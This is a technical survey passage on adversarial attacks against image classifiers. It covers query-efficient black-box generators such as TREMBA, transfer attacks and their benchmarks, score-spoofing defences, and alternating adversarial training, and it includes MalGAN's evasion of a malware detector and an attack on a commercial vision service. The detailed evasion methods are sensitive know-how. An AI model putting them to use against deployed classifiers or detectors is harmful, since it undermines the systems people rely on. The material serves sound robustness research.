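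REINFORCE gives the same average update as the random-direction estimator when the reward is a score and the randomness comes from Gaussian noise added to the generator's output. The finite-difference version subtracts the score at the unperturbed point, which reduces the variance of the update without changing its average. Huang and Zhang write their gradient estimate in the REINFORCE form.

With labels alone, the method has trouble getting started. If no sampled perturbation fools the target, every R(aᵢ) is zero, so the estimate is zero and θ doesn't change. Suppose the generator for the two-input target can only raise or lower each coordinate by 0.6. The four possible margins from (1, 0.5) are −0.3, 0.9, 2.1 and 3.3. An attacker who sees scores can tell that 0.9 is closer to success than 3.3, but one who sees only labels can't distinguish the three failures.

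Suppose the generator chooses a direction for each of two coordinates, using a separate sigmoid for each, and starts with a probability of one half for each direction. It succeeds only when both choices are right, which happens a quarter of the time. With a step size of 1, the first success raises the probability of each correct choice to 62% and the chance of getting both right to 39%. Successes then come more often, and learning speeds up.

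For a photograph, trying random patterns may never produce a first success. The output of the linear unit described earlier changes by about 10.5 when every input shifts in the best direction, but typically by only 0.027 when the directions are random, because the shifts mostly cancel. Overcoming a margin of 1.5 would take a pattern 55 times as effective as a typical random one.

MalGAN gets the same yes-or-no answers but avoids this problem because its surrogate also learns from the detector's labels for benign programs. The surrogate can therefore provide a useful gradient before any malware has got past the detector.

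### Pretraining the generator

Another way to avoid the difficult start is to train the generator on surrogates before querying the target. Huang and Zhang do this in TREMBA, whose generator consists of an encoder that compresses the image into a short list of numbers, z, and a decoder that turns z into a perturbation. They train both parts against four ImageNet classifiers that the attacker holds, using the logit margin loss.

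To attack a new target, the attacker uses the encoder to get a starting z for the image. The attacker then tries random changes to z and uses the target's scores to estimate how to adjust it. The search covers far fewer values than the image has pixels, and the decoder already tends to produce patterns that fool classifiers. The queries change z for one image and do not train the generator, so each new image needs its own search.

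When each pixel could change by at most 8 brightness levels, TREMBA's untargeted attacks fooled four ImageNet classifiers every time, averaging 61 to 183 queries per image. Random-direction search on the pixels needed 872 to 1,255. When the target class was "tench", a kind of fish, TREMBA needed 853 to 1,210 queries and the pixel search needed more than 10,000. In a very small test on Google's commercial image-recognition service, which allowed larger pixel changes, TREMBA changed the top label of nine out of ten photographs, using eight queries on average.

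TREMBA's improvement seems to come mostly from its pretraining on attacks, since searching fewer numbers can't explain it alone. AutoZOOM, an earlier attack, also searches a compressed representation, but its decoder only learned to reconstruct images. In the "tench" test, AutoZOOM succeeded at most 32% of the time, compared with at least 96% for TREMBA. Classifiers trained to resist attacks remained much harder to fool. TREMBA fooled a defended ImageNet classifier 49.6% of the time, even though its surrogate had a similar defence.

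| Attack | Answers used | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAZE (Kariyappa and colleagues) | Scores | 30 million | A copy of the classifier |
| MalGAN (Hu and Tan) | Labels | About 1.3 million | A trained generator |
| NES, as run by Huang and Zhang | Scores | 872 to 1,255 | One altered photograph |
| TREMBA (Huang and Zhang) | Scores | 61 to 183 | One altered photograph |
| Contract and Conquer (Chistyakova and Pautov) | Labels | About 490 | One altered photograph |

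The budgets and targets differ, so the table shows only the rough scale. A generator that took 610,000 queries to train would start to save queries after 610 images if the alternative used 1,000 queries per image, or after 6,100 if it used 100.

### Defences that spoil the estimate

The owner of the target can make the returned scores less useful. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) multiplies all the logits by a new random number for each query, which never changes the top class. Suppose the two-input target multiplies its margin by 2 on one query and by 1 on the next. An attacker measuring the slope for x₁ would see 3.0 at (1, 0.5) and 1.7 at (1.1, 0.5), and estimate −13 instead of 2. Averaging over repeated queries recovers the right direction but takes many more queries. Generator training already averages over many images, so random scores might hinder it less than they hinder a per-input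 attack.

An attacker can't average out a consistent bias in the scores. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) uses the classifier's Jacobian to choose misleading scores. The method keeps the top label, limits how far the probabilities may move, and searches for scores whose apparent gradient points away from the true one. The classifier doesn't change, but computing an answer takes about 15% longer.

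The tests of the defence limited each attack to 1,000 queries per image. One attack was Square Attack, which changes random squares of the image and keeps the changes that lower the margin. On CIFAR-10, the defence cut Square Attack's success rate from 87.8% to 4.2% under an ℓ2 budget, and from 99.4% to 30.7% under an ℓ∞ budget. It caused no loss of accuracy on clean images.

The explanation for these results is less convincing. According to the theory, the attack slows down most when the angle between the apparent gradient and the true one is more than 90 degrees. For ten ImageNet photographs, the average angles ranged from 24.5 to 84.4 degrees, so following the apparent gradient would, on average, still lead partly in the right direction. Something else may account for much of the drop in success.

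Javeri and colleagues also tested two attacks designed to get around defences, this time on a vision transformer. The better one succeeded 30.1% of the time, less than the 33.8% they report for ordinary ℓ∞ Square Attack on the same classifier. The two attacks include one that averages the answers to repeated queries, which can't help against a defence that always gives the same answer to the same query. These results therefore don't show how the defence would hold up against an attack designed specifically for it. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) is another defence applied to the returned scores, and it is aimed at attackers who adapt.

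An attacker could adapt to the gradient-confusion defence most simply by ignoring the scores. The defence leaves every top label correct, so the attacker could distil a surrogate from the labels, as MalGAN does, or run a label-only attack on each image. Chistyakova and Pautov needed about 490 labels per photograph, less than half the queries allowed in the tests of the defence, but they also changed the images more.

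## Can a generator fool models it was never trained against?

An attacker who can't query the target has to train the generator on a surrogate and hope that its perturbations transfer to the target. Perturbations from early generators transferred badly. Newer generators often fool ordinary image classifiers they weren't trained against, but they have had very little effect on a classifier built to resist attack.

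### Overfitting to a frozen classifier

A generator trained against one classifier learns to exploit both the weaknesses that most classifiers share and the quirks of that one, because its loss doesn't distinguish between them. Exploiting the quirks doesn't help it fool other classifiers. This is a form of overfitting, in which a network learns details of its training conditions that don't hold outside them.

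Baluja and Fischer measured the effect with five digit classifiers, here called A to E. They trained one generator against A alone and another against A, C and D together, then tested both on all five. The table shows how often each classifier predicted the attacker's chosen class.

| Classifier | Generator trained against A | Generator trained against A, C and D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82.5% | 93.6% |
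| B | 15.7% | 34.7% |
| C | 16.1% | 88.1% |
| D | 7.7% | 82.7% |
| E | 28.9% | 64.1% |

B has the same architecture as A but started from different random weights. The first generator still fooled B no more often than it fooled C or E, so it had learned about A's particular weights and not just its architecture. The second generator fooled B and E, which it was never trained against, much more often than the first did, although most of its altered digits fooled only one of the two.

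The two-input target from earlier shows why a second surrogate helps. When trained on the surrogate with margin 3x₂, the generator learned to lower x₂, which raised the target's margin at (1, 0.5) from 1.5 to 2.1. A surrogate with margin 1.5x₁ fits the clean inputs equally well. If the attacker trains on both surrogates, the generator lowers x₁ too, and the target's margin falls to 0.9. This doesn't fool the target, but the perturbation now reduces the margin from its clean value of 1.5 instead of increasing it.

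Some of the improvement on digits may have come from larger changes to the images. If Baluja and Fischer added the three fooling losses together, the penalty for changing the image counted for relatively less, so the generator could make larger changes. That would explain why its success on A also rose, from 82.5% to 93.6%. But larger changes can't be the whole explanation, because when Baluja and Fischer doubled the weight of the similarity penalty, success on the three training classifiers fell while success on B and E rose to 37.9% and 70.2%. The heavier penalty may have made it harder for the generator to exploit quirks of the training classifiers.

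### Transfer in one direction

Poursaeed and colleagues trained universal perturbations for photographs against one classifier and tested them on others. They limited the perturbations to an ℓ2 norm of 2,000, with pixel values from 0 to 255. The table gives fooling rates.

| Trained against | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 93.9% | 89.6% | 52.2% |
| VGG-19 | 88.0% | 94.9% | 49.0% |
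| ResNet-152 | 31.9% | 30.6% | 79.5% |
| VGG-16 and VGG-19 | 90.5% | 90.1% | 54.1% |

Patterns trained on either VGG network fooled ResNet-152 about half the time, but the pattern trained on ResNet-152 fooled the VGG networks less than a third of the time. This is partly because the ResNet-152 pattern was weaker even on its own target, where it changed only 79.5% of labels. But it also transferred worse relative to that rate.

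Training against both VGG networks raised the fooling rate on ResNet-152 by only two points over VGG-16 alone. The two networks share a design and differ in depth, so a pattern that fools both may exploit something peculiar to that design. Extra surrogates probably help most when they differ from one another. Hashemi, Bär and colleagues (2020) also trained a universal-perturbation generator on several source models to raise its fooling rate on an unknown model, in *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models*.

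### Rewarding the change in the scores

The other way to reduce overfitting is to change what the generator gets rewarded for. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, argue that plain cross-entropy ignores how the classifier responded to the clean image. Their "relativistic" loss applies cross-entropy to the difference between the two sets of logits. If z holds the clean image's logits and z′ the altered image's, the generator maximises

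−log [ exp(z′_y − z_y) / Σₖ exp(z′ₖ − zₖ) ]

where y is the label the frozen classifier gives the clean image, so the attacker needs no human labels.

Suppose the logits for "panda", "gibbon" and "bear" are 12, 1 and 0, and the perturbation changes them to 11, 2 and 0. The classifier still assigns almost all the probability to "panda", and plain cross-entropy is about 0.0001. The changes in the logits are −1, 1 and 0, which give a relativistic loss of 2.41. A perturbation that shifted the logits from 2, 1 and 0 to 1, 2 and 0 would give the same relativistic loss, even though it changes the classifier's answer to "gibbon".

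This also deals with the vanishing gradients described earlier. Before the generator changes an image, all the differences are zero, so the softmax assigns each of the C classes probability 1/C. However confident the classifier is, the gradient for the true class's logit then has magnitude 1 − 1/C, which is 0.999 for 1,000 classes. Every image therefore starts with nearly the same influence on the generator.

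To test the loss, Naseer and colleagues trained generators on paintings against a frozen ResNet-152, then used them to attack other classifiers on ImageNet photographs.

| Loss | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | SqueezeNet | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 79.2% | 79.0% | 69.3% | 66.5% |
| Relativistic | 87.0% | 85.9% | 77.8% | 75.2% |

The gain is 7 to 9 points on every classifier. Naseer and colleagues attribute it to a "contrastive" signal that doesn't depend on the kind of image used in training, but their gradient analysis suggests a simpler explanation, that the loss trains a stronger generator. The comparison has no figure for ResNet-152 itself, so it doesn't show whether the loss improves transfer specifically or the attack in general. Comparing the loss with the logit margin loss, which also keeps its gradient when the classifier is confident, would help settle this.

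Their targeted version loses the relativistic part. It adds the cross-entropy for the attacker's class on the altered image to the cross-entropy for the true class on the clean image. The second term is constant because the generator can't affect the clean image and the classifier is frozen. It therefore contributes no gradient, leaving only the ordinary targeted loss to train the generator.

These results also show that the one-way transfer Poursaeed and colleagues found, which was poor from ResNet to VGG, isn't a fixed property of the two architectures. With plain cross-entropy, a generator that Naseer and colleagues trained on ResNet-152 fooled VGG-16 79.2% of the time, compared with 31.9% in the earlier test. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Naseer and colleagues used a generator that takes each image as input and limited the change in a different norm.

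### A surrogate for a different task

An attacker may not even have a surrogate trained for the same task as the target. Naseer and colleagues tested this case by training generators against ChexNet, a classifier of chest X-rays, and using them to attack ImageNet classifiers. The table gives fooling rates when each pixel can change by at most 10 brightness levels, and includes random noise under the same limit for comparison.

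| Perturbation | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 23.6% | 18.1% | 17.1% |
| Generator trained on chest X-rays | 40.8% | 22.0% | 20.5% |
| Generator trained on paintings | 47.1% | 31.5% | 29.0% |
| Generator trained on comics | 48.5% | 33.7% | 31.8% |

All three generators beat random noise, even though ChexNet classifies only X-rays. However, its developers started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, so it may have kept some features that ImageNet classifiers share. The margin over noise is also often small. On ResNet-50, the X-ray generator changed only four more labels per hundred than noise did, and on VGG-19, noise alone reached about half the best generator's rate. With a limit of 16 levels, the rate on ResNet-50 rose to 51.8% for the comics generator and 25.8% for noise.

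The noise row also helps in interpreting other experiments. Part of a 30% fooling rate on an unfamiliar classifier may come from images so close to a decision boundary that almost any disturbance changes their label, rather than from transfer.

### Pushing features apart

A generator called LTP, from 2021, leaves the classifier's final answer out of its training altogether. As Wang and colleagues describe it, LTP maximises the distance between the surrogate's feature maps for the clean and altered images. A feature map is the set of activations in one of the classifier's inner layers. If h(x) stands for the activations at the chosen layer, the generator maximises

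‖h(x′) − h(x)‖²

while the perturbation stays within the budget.

Training on feature distance assumes that different classifiers tend to learn similar features in their middle layers but combine them into class scores differently. The surrogate and target therefore differ most in their last layers, so it works better to leave those layers out of the generator's loss. Suppose both classifiers compute features h₁ and h₂, but the surrogate's margin is h₁ and the target's is h₂. Training the generator on the surrogate's margin would not reward changes to h₂, so the attack could leave the target's margin unchanged. Training on feature distance rewards changes to both features.

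However, it rewards a change in either direction, so raising h₂ counts as much as lowering it, even though raising it makes the target more confident in the right answer. This probably matters less in a real network with thousands of features than in the example. The clean image's features already support the correct class, so a large shift is more likely to weaken that support than to strengthen it.

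The gradient of the squared distance is zero when the two feature maps are identical, so a generator that initially leaves the image unchanged would never learn from this loss. The attacker therefore has to initialize it with weights that already alter the image somewhat.

Feature distance needs neither labels nor classes, so the surrogate doesn't have to be a classifier. A 2025 attack called DSVA trains its generator on features from DINO and MAE, two models trained on unlabelled images. Both are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them as a sequence. DSVA combines DINO's features, which capture overall structure, with MAE's, which capture local texture.

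### Making different models agree on one wrong class

Targeted transfer is harder than untargeted transfer because the unfamiliar classifier must predict one specific wrong class. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) argue in *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* that earlier methods transfer poorly because they rely on class boundaries, which differ between models. An image that barely crosses the surrogate's boundary into "tench" may not cross the target model's.

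Their generator, TTP, aims for the middle of the class instead. It learns to make altered photographs produce the same kind of outputs from the surrogate as real photographs of a tench do. TTP measures the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence

KL(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ · log(pᵢ/qᵢ)

where P and Q are two sets of probabilities. The divergence is zero only when they match. If real tench photographs typically get 80% for "tench" and most of the rest for other fish, TTP rewards the generator for reproducing that whole pattern. An ordinary targeted loss would reward only the probability of "tench".

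TTP applies the same objective to randomly transformed copies of the training images. A further term trains the generator to make the similarities among altered images in a batch match those among the real ones. Naseer and colleagues report that a generator trained against a VGG-19 network made a WideResNet predict the chosen class 32.63% of the time, four times the rate of the best earlier generator and sixteen times that of a per-input iterative attack.

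M3D (2023) uses the fact that the failure rate on the target is at most the failure rate on the surrogate plus the rate at which the two models disagree. This holds because an altered image that the surrogate assigns to the chosen class can fail on the target only if the models disagree about it. An attacker can't measure disagreement with a target it can't query, so M3D uses two surrogates and trains the generator to reduce both the classification loss and the disagreement between the surrogates. This is a good substitute only if the surrogates differ from each other in much the same way as the target differs from them.

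AIM, from 2025, gives the generator a second input, an image that represents the chosen class. A module inside the generator extracts the image's content and injects it while the generator builds the perturbation. This is meant to supply information about the class that doesn't depend on how one surrogate model represents it.

### The 2026 benchmark

Published transfer rates are hard to compare because papers use different models, images and perturbation budgets. In February 2026, Wang and colleagues ran more than a hundred transfer attacks under the same conditions, using 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. They tested each attack on eight ordinary classifiers (four convolutional networks and four vision transformers) and five defences. One defence is a classifier trained on adversarial examples, and the others remove or drown out the perturbation.

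The table shows the seven untargeted attacks that the benchmark classes as generation-based. The cross-domain attack is the relativistic one from 2019.

| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | ViT | Adversarially trained model | Average of all 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | 99.6% | 99.8% | 53.5% | 41.1% | 75.07% |
| Cross-domain | 97.1% | 99.2% | 38.4% | 42.1% | 69.64% |
| DSVA | 68.0% | 90.3% | 56.3% | 42.5% | 58.52% |
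| GE-AdvGAN | 68.1% | 90.1% | 18.1% | 41.2% | 52.24% |
| DiffAttack | 92.3% | 51.3% | 30.7% | 45.7% | 48.19% |
| ADA | 71.7% | 89.4% | 18.1% | 38.4% | 44.05% |
| FAP | 87.0% | 68.4% | 16.0% | 41.8% | 42.85% |

LTP has the highest average, which supports the case for attacking features. It also fooled Swin, another vision transformer, 94.1% of the time. DSVA, a generator trained on transformer features, did slightly better than LTP on ViT, as might be expected, but much worse on Swin, at 53.1%.

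Two of the methods in the table, DiffAttack and FAP, look more like per-input attacks than generators in the sense used here. Wang and colleagues describe DiffAttack as manipulating the internal representation of a diffusion model, and FAP as optimising the perturbation on selected frequencies of the image.

It is also unclear which columns measure transfer. Wang and colleagues make adversarial examples on ResNet-50 unless they state otherwise, and they repeat this beside the results for most other kinds of attack but not for the generators. Three generators, DSVA, GE-AdvGAN and ADA, did about 18 to 22 points worse on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16, which would be strange if ResNet-50 had been the training target. DSVA's description names only DINO and MAE as its sources of features. The ResNet-50 column may be a white-box result for some rows and a transfer result for others, and the VGG-16 column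 may be the white-box result for some rows. The averages include every column, so they mix white-box and transfer results.

For targeted attacks, M3D averaged 46.8%, TTP 29.9% and AIM, the newest of the three, 23.2%. M3D matched or beat TTP on all 13 models. The surrogate is uncertain here too. On ViT, M3D reached 32.5% and the other two 8.0% and 12.2%, so transferring a targeted attack to a very different architecture is still difficult.

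Wang and colleagues warn that comparing attacks across categories "may be misleading", because the methods aren't mutually exclusive. An attacker can combine ideas that the benchmark tests separately, for example by training a generator on randomly transformed images or against an improved surrogate. They recommend comparing attacks within a category and then testing how well the categories combine.

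Two practical choices can also distort a transfer score. Some studies test perturbed images without first saving them as files, so pixel values can have many decimal places. A real attacker usually has to save the image, which rounds each value to a whole brightness level. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend saving images before testing them. They also point out that torchvision, PyTorch's library of vision models, now provides ResNet weights that are more robust than the old ones. If two studies both attack a ResNet-50, one target may be harder to fool than the other.

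### Why everything scores about 40% on the robust model

The seven attacks scored between 38.4% and 45.7% on the adversarially trained model. Single-step FGSM scored 40.0%, and its ten-step version scored 39.7% even though it hardly transfers, with a success rate of 7.5% on ViT. Since good and bad attacks score about the same on the adversarially trained model, the score probably doesn't measure how strong an attack is.

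The likely cause is the model's error on clean images. The benchmark's formula doesn't exclude images that the model already got wrong, so an attack that changed nothing would score the model's ordinary error rate. Wang and colleagues don't report that rate, but it can be estimated from their results. A transferred perturbation should seldom correct a mistake, so the clean error is probably no higher than the lowest score, 38.4%. It is unlikely to be much lower, because then attacks of such different strength would all have to cause the same large number of new errors.

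If the clean error is 38%, LTP's score of 41.1% means that it fooled the model on about 5% of the photographs the model would otherwise have classified correctly. DiffAttack, the best of the seven, fooled it on about 12%. Against randomised smoothing, another defence, LTP scored 29.4% and FGSM 26.8%, which suggests that this model also misclassifies many photographs without being attacked. A third defence, which filters the image before classifying it, misclassifies almost none, because ADA scored only 1.4% against it. The averages in the table therefore include clean errors, which are large for some models and close to zero for others. These errors don't change the ranking of the attacks, but they make all of them look more successful than they were.

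Targeted scores are less affected by the model's ordinary errors, because a model that is wrong 38% of the time will rarely give the one wrong answer the attacker chose. On the adversarially trained model, TTP and M3D each reached 0.2% and AIM reached 0.1%.

The robust model can be fooled by transfer within a budget of 16/255. OPS, a per-input attack from 2025 that randomly transforms and perturbs the image while computing gradients, scored 60.9% on it untargeted and 45.2% targeted. The targeted result is odd, since the same attack reached only 19.7% on the undefended VGG-16, and it should be tested again before anyone relies on it. The untargeted result is less surprising, and is enough to show that the generators failed on images for which an effective perturbation existed within the budget.

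### Choosing the surrogate

The surrogate may matter more than the generator's objective. The clearest evidence in the benchmark comes from DRA, a per-input method that fine-tunes the surrogate before attacking it. Fine-tuning brings the surrogate's input gradient closer to the gradient of the data distribution, the direction in which an image becomes more or less typical of its class. A perturbation that follows this gradient makes the image less typical of its class, which should affect other classifiers too.

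The benchmark's usual attack, a ten-step gradient method with momentum, averaged 38.3% with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, while DRA averaged 86.4%. On the adversarially trained model, the scores were 40.6% and 70.8%. That model's clean error was 38%, so DRA fooled it on about half of the photographs it would have got right.

Slightly robust models may also make good surrogates. The title of a 2024 paper on how to train surrogates for transfer, *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, implies that they do (the accompanying code collection is *TransferAttackSurrogates*). A plausible reason is that a model trained to ignore faint, idiosyncratic patterns can be fooled only by changing features that other models also use.

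That could create a dilemma for a developer who wants to publish a robust classifier, because attackers can download it and use it to attack other developers' classifiers. The effect is still a prediction for generators. The benchmark tests each category of attack separately, so it never trains a generator against a surrogate like DRA's. That experiment would only require replacing the frozen classifier, and it would show whether the generators' near-total failure on the robust model comes from the generators or from the surrogates they trained on.

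## How does this differ from training classifier and generator in alternation?

With a frozen target, the attacker has only the generator's weights θ to choose:

max over θ: average of L(f(x + G(x; θ)), y)

Minimising the negative of this average is the same problem. In alternating training, the classifier's weights, written w here, change too, and each update to them lowers the loss that the generator's updates raise:

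min over w, max over θ: average of L(f_w(x), y) + λ · L(f_w(x + G(x; θ)), y)

This is a min-max problem. The term L(f_w(x), y) keeps the classifier accurate on clean inputs, and λ sets how much the altered inputs count. *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (Wang and Yu, 2019) solves this problem with λ = 1 and contrasts this approach with those of Baluja and Fischer and of Xiao and colleagues, who keep the target classifier fixed.

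The generator's loss is harder to interpret when both networks learn. If the target is frozen and the loss falls, the generator has become better at fooling it. In alternating training, the loss could also fall because the classifier got worse. If the generator stops succeeding, the classifier may be robust, or the generator may not yet have adapted to the classifier's latest update.

### Four similar arrangements

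A generative adversarial network (GAN), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, has no classifier to fool. Its generator turns random numbers z into images, and its discriminator D learns to tell those images from real ones:

min over G, max over D: average of log D(x) + log(1 − D(G(z)))

Ideally, training ends when the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones and the discriminator performs no better than chance. The developer then usually keeps the generator and discards the discriminator.

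In the attack by Xiao and colleagues, the generator trains against an added discriminator while the target classifier stays frozen. Readers can confuse the discriminator with the target because Wang and Yu call the classifier under attack a "discriminative network", even though it sorts images into ordinary classes.

In PGD adversarial training, the attacker has no weights at all:

min over w: average of [ max over δ within ε: L(f_w(x + δ), y) ]

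For each batch, the developer runs PGD against the current classifier to find a perturbation δ for every image, then updates the classifier on the altered images. Mądry and colleagues made this the standard defence in 2017. PGD starts afresh on each batch, so the attack is always fitted to the current classifier.

| Arrangement | Weights that change | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Generative adversarial network | Generator and discriminator | A generator of realistic images |
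| Frozen target with a discriminator | Generator and discriminator | A generator that attacks that target |
| Classifier and generator in turn | Generator and classifier | A hardened classifier, sometimes also the generator |
| PGD adversarial training | Classifier only | A hardened classifier |

Dynamic distillation also updates two networks in turn, the generator and a copy of the target classifier, but the target itself stays frozen. When developers train an attacking and a defending language model together, both models learn, as in the third row.

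### A threshold that follows the latest attack

Suppose each input is a single number, and the classifier labels it "A" if it is above a threshold and "B" if it is below. Class A is at 1, class B is at −2, and the threshold starts at 0. The attacker's budget allows it to move an input by up to 1.2 in either direction.

A generator trained against this classifier learns to move A from 1 to −0.2, which is below the threshold of 0, so the classifier labels it B. Moving B up to −0.8 would not work, because it would still be below the threshold. The developer adds the attack to the training set with its correct label, A, and retrains. Retraining puts the threshold midway between the closest examples of the two classes, which are now A at −0.2 and B at −2, so the threshold moves to −1.1.

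The old attack now fails, but a new generator can move B to −0.8, which is above −1.1. What happens next depends on what the developer keeps:

| Attacks in the training set | New threshold | Best attack on it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at −0.2 | −1.1 | Move B to −0.8 | Succeeds |
| A at −0.2 and B at −0.8 | −0.5 | Either | Fails |
| B at −0.8 only | 0.1 | Move A to −0.2 | Succeeds |

If the developer retrains on both the old and new attacks, the threshold moves to −0.5 and no attack within the budget works. If the developer retrains on only the new attack, the threshold moves to 0.1 and the original attack works again. Retraining on the original attack alone moves the threshold back to −1.1, and the cycle repeats forever. Each retrained classifier resists the attack it was just trained on, so a developer who tested only that attack would report success every time.

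Any threshold between −0.8 and −0.2 is robust. A developer who started at −0.5, the midpoint of the clean inputs, would have had a robust threshold by luck. But every threshold between −2 and 1 classifies the clean inputs perfectly, so the developer couldn't use accuracy on clean inputs to identify a robust one.

### Cycling in practice

In *Machine vs Machine*, Hamm and Mehra (2017) ran this experiment on handwritten digits, with FGSM in place of a generator. In each round they attacked the current classifier, then retrained it on an equal mix of clean and newly attacked images. The table gives error rates when each pixel could change by 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1.

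| Classifier | First attack | Second attack | New attack on this classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 93.3% | 21.5% | 93.3% |
| After round 1 | 1.1% | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| After round 2 | 90.4% | 1.0% | 84.0% |
| After round 80 | 8.7% | 5.3% | 13.1% |

Retraining on the second attack removed almost all the protection against the first. But unlike the threshold, the network did not cycle forever. After 80 rounds it resisted most FGSM attacks, perhaps because a network with many weights can adapt to a new attack without losing everything it learned from the old ones.

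That improvement was less reliable than it looks. With a limit of 0.4, a new FGSM attack on the classifier from round 80 caused only 3.1% errors, while FGSM images made against the original network caused 68.8%. An attack using the current weights should do at least as well as one made for an older version, so the current gradients were probably misleading FGSM.

Hamm and Mehra then froze the hardened classifiers and trained an attack network against each one. At the limit of 0.2, the network trained against the round 80 classifier caused errors on every test image. The attack networks also received each image's true label, which the generators described earlier mostly did not. Training against a frozen classifier is a much better test than checking whether the classifier resists the attack network it was trained with, and it is also what an attacker would do.

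Cycling can occur even when both sides make only tiny updates. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, give the example

min over x, max over y: x · y

The defender controls x and the attacker controls y. The equilibrium is (0, 0), where neither can gain by moving alone. Each gradient step changes x by −y times the step size, and y by x times the step size. From (1, 0), y rises, which pushes x down through zero. Once x is negative, y falls, and the pair keeps circling the equilibrium. With simultaneous updates the circle widens, but only by about 0.03% per lap at their step size of 0.0001.

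One remedy is to update the defender in a way that allows for the attacker's next move. Hamm and Mehra add a penalty to the classifier's loss:

loss + (γ/2) · ‖gradient of the loss with respect to θ‖²

The gradient measures how much the attacker could gain from another small step, so the penalty favours classifiers that keep this gain small. In the x · y example, the gradient with respect to y is x, so the penalty is γx²/2. The defender's update becomes −(y + γx), and if γ is larger than the step size, the extra term turns the circle into a spiral that converges to (0, 0).

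On digits, the penalty made little difference at small budgets. At a budget of 0.4, a newly trained attack network caused an error rate of 36.4% on the classifier trained with the penalty, compared with 89.7% on the one trained by plain alternation. But on CIFAR-10, the two methods performed about the same.

*Minimax Optimization with Smooth Algorithmic Adversaries* (2021) uses a related approach that includes each update's effect on the opponent's response in the gradient. On a toy GAN, the generator's parameter converged steadily to its optimum. Omitting this effect slowed convergence and, in adversarial training, produced a less robust classifier.

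Wang and Yu used a penalty like Hamm and Mehra's and also updated the generator more often than the classifier. They found that with equal updates, the classifier tended to become too strong for the generator. Training could then settle at a point where the generator seemed unable to improve, even though more steps would have made it stronger. They therefore took five generator steps for each classifier step, or 25 on handwritten digits.

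### Is it enough to keep every attack?

Baluja and Fischer proposed a version of alternating training in 2017 but did not test it. The developer would save a checkpoint of the partly trained classifier and train several generators against it, each aimed at a different wrong class. Outputs that still fooled the current classifier and stayed close to the originals would replace part of each training batch. When a generator stopped succeeding, the developer would train a new one for another randomly chosen class. Baluja and Fischer thought this was practical because generators train much faster than the classifier.

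Each generator in this scheme trains against a frozen checkpoint, but the classifier itself keeps learning. The variety of attacks was meant to make it more robust. The replacement rule has a weakness, though, because it discards any attack that the classifier currently resists. In the threshold example, it would drop the attack on A once the threshold reached −1.1, and the cycle would restart. Using several generators at once or keeping some old attacks in the training data would reduce this risk.

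Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, tested a scheme that discards nothing. Their generator draws handwritten digits from scratch, so it has no perturbation budget. Each round has three steps:

1. The generator returns to its original pretrained weights, then trains for 5,000 steps against the frozen classifier.
2. It produces 80,000 new images, which join all those from earlier rounds.
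3. The classifier trains on the whole collection until it gets almost all of it right.

After 30 rounds, the collection held about 2.4 million generated images. The retrained generator still fooled the classifier more than 80% of the time.

Remembering every attack was enough for the threshold because only two mattered, A at −0.2 and B at −0.8. A generator with no budget has far more ways to draw a digit, and Dunn and colleagues conclude that it seems unlikely to run out of new attacks.

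The way the experiment labels images weakens this conclusion. The 80% success rate includes any image that the classifier labels differently from the digit the generator was asked to draw, even if the image doesn't show that digit. In a separate test against another classifier, human labels confirmed about 80% of the apparent successes. If about a fifth of the training images also showed the wrong digit, the classifier was learning from many false labels, and some of its later "errors" were correct answers.

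The training schedule also favoured the generator. Dunn and colleagues report that adversarial training quickly defeated an older attack, which searches for inputs to a GAN whose weights stay fixed. They credit their own attack's success to retraining the generator. But the classifier trained on fresh examples of the older attack at every step, whereas it received new examples from their generator only once per round. Updating the classifier and the generator step by step would show how much of the difference comes from the attack itself.

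### Do learned attackers match PGD as training partners?

PGD makes adversarial training slow. Jiang and colleagues report that one pass over CIFAR-10 took 107 seconds with ordinary training and 1,311 seconds with PGD. Training against a learned attacker could save much of that time if the resulting classifier were equally robust. The usual measure of robustness is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under a stated attack.

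Lee, Han and Lee (2017) made an early attempt at alternating training in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*. Their generator receives the gradient of the correct class's probability with respect to the image and turns it into a perturbation. The generator and classifier alternate single training steps, and the classifier's loss weights clean and perturbed images equally. They found the resulting classifier more robust than one trained with the fast gradient sign method, but plotted the robust accuracies without giving the numbers.

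Lee and colleagues tested only single-step attacks, made on either the classifier itself or another network, so their results don't show how the defence would perform against PGD. They argue that the generator stays close to its best response if the classifier changes slowly enough, but they set the classifier's learning rate a thousand times higher than the generator's, so it is doubtful that the generator kept up.

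Later designs differ mainly in what the generator receives. Wang and Yu give it the image. Jiang and colleagues compare three designs: one receives only the image, one also receives the classifier's current gradient, and one repeats the second design for two steps. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (Baytaş and Deb, 2021) gives the generator only random numbers. This generator learns to push the classifier's internal features for altered images away from those for clean images, and the classifier learns to bring them back together.

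All three groups report results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of about 8 brightness levels:

| Source | Training attacker | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | PGD steps in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Yu | Generator, image only | 91.1% | 44.3% | 10 |
| Wang and Yu | PGD | 75.3% | 41.2% | 10 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Generator, image only | 94.5% | 0.01% | 20 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Generator, image and gradient | 85.8% | 51.2% | 20 |
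| Jiang and colleagues | The same, two steps | 85.4% | 54.3% | 20 |
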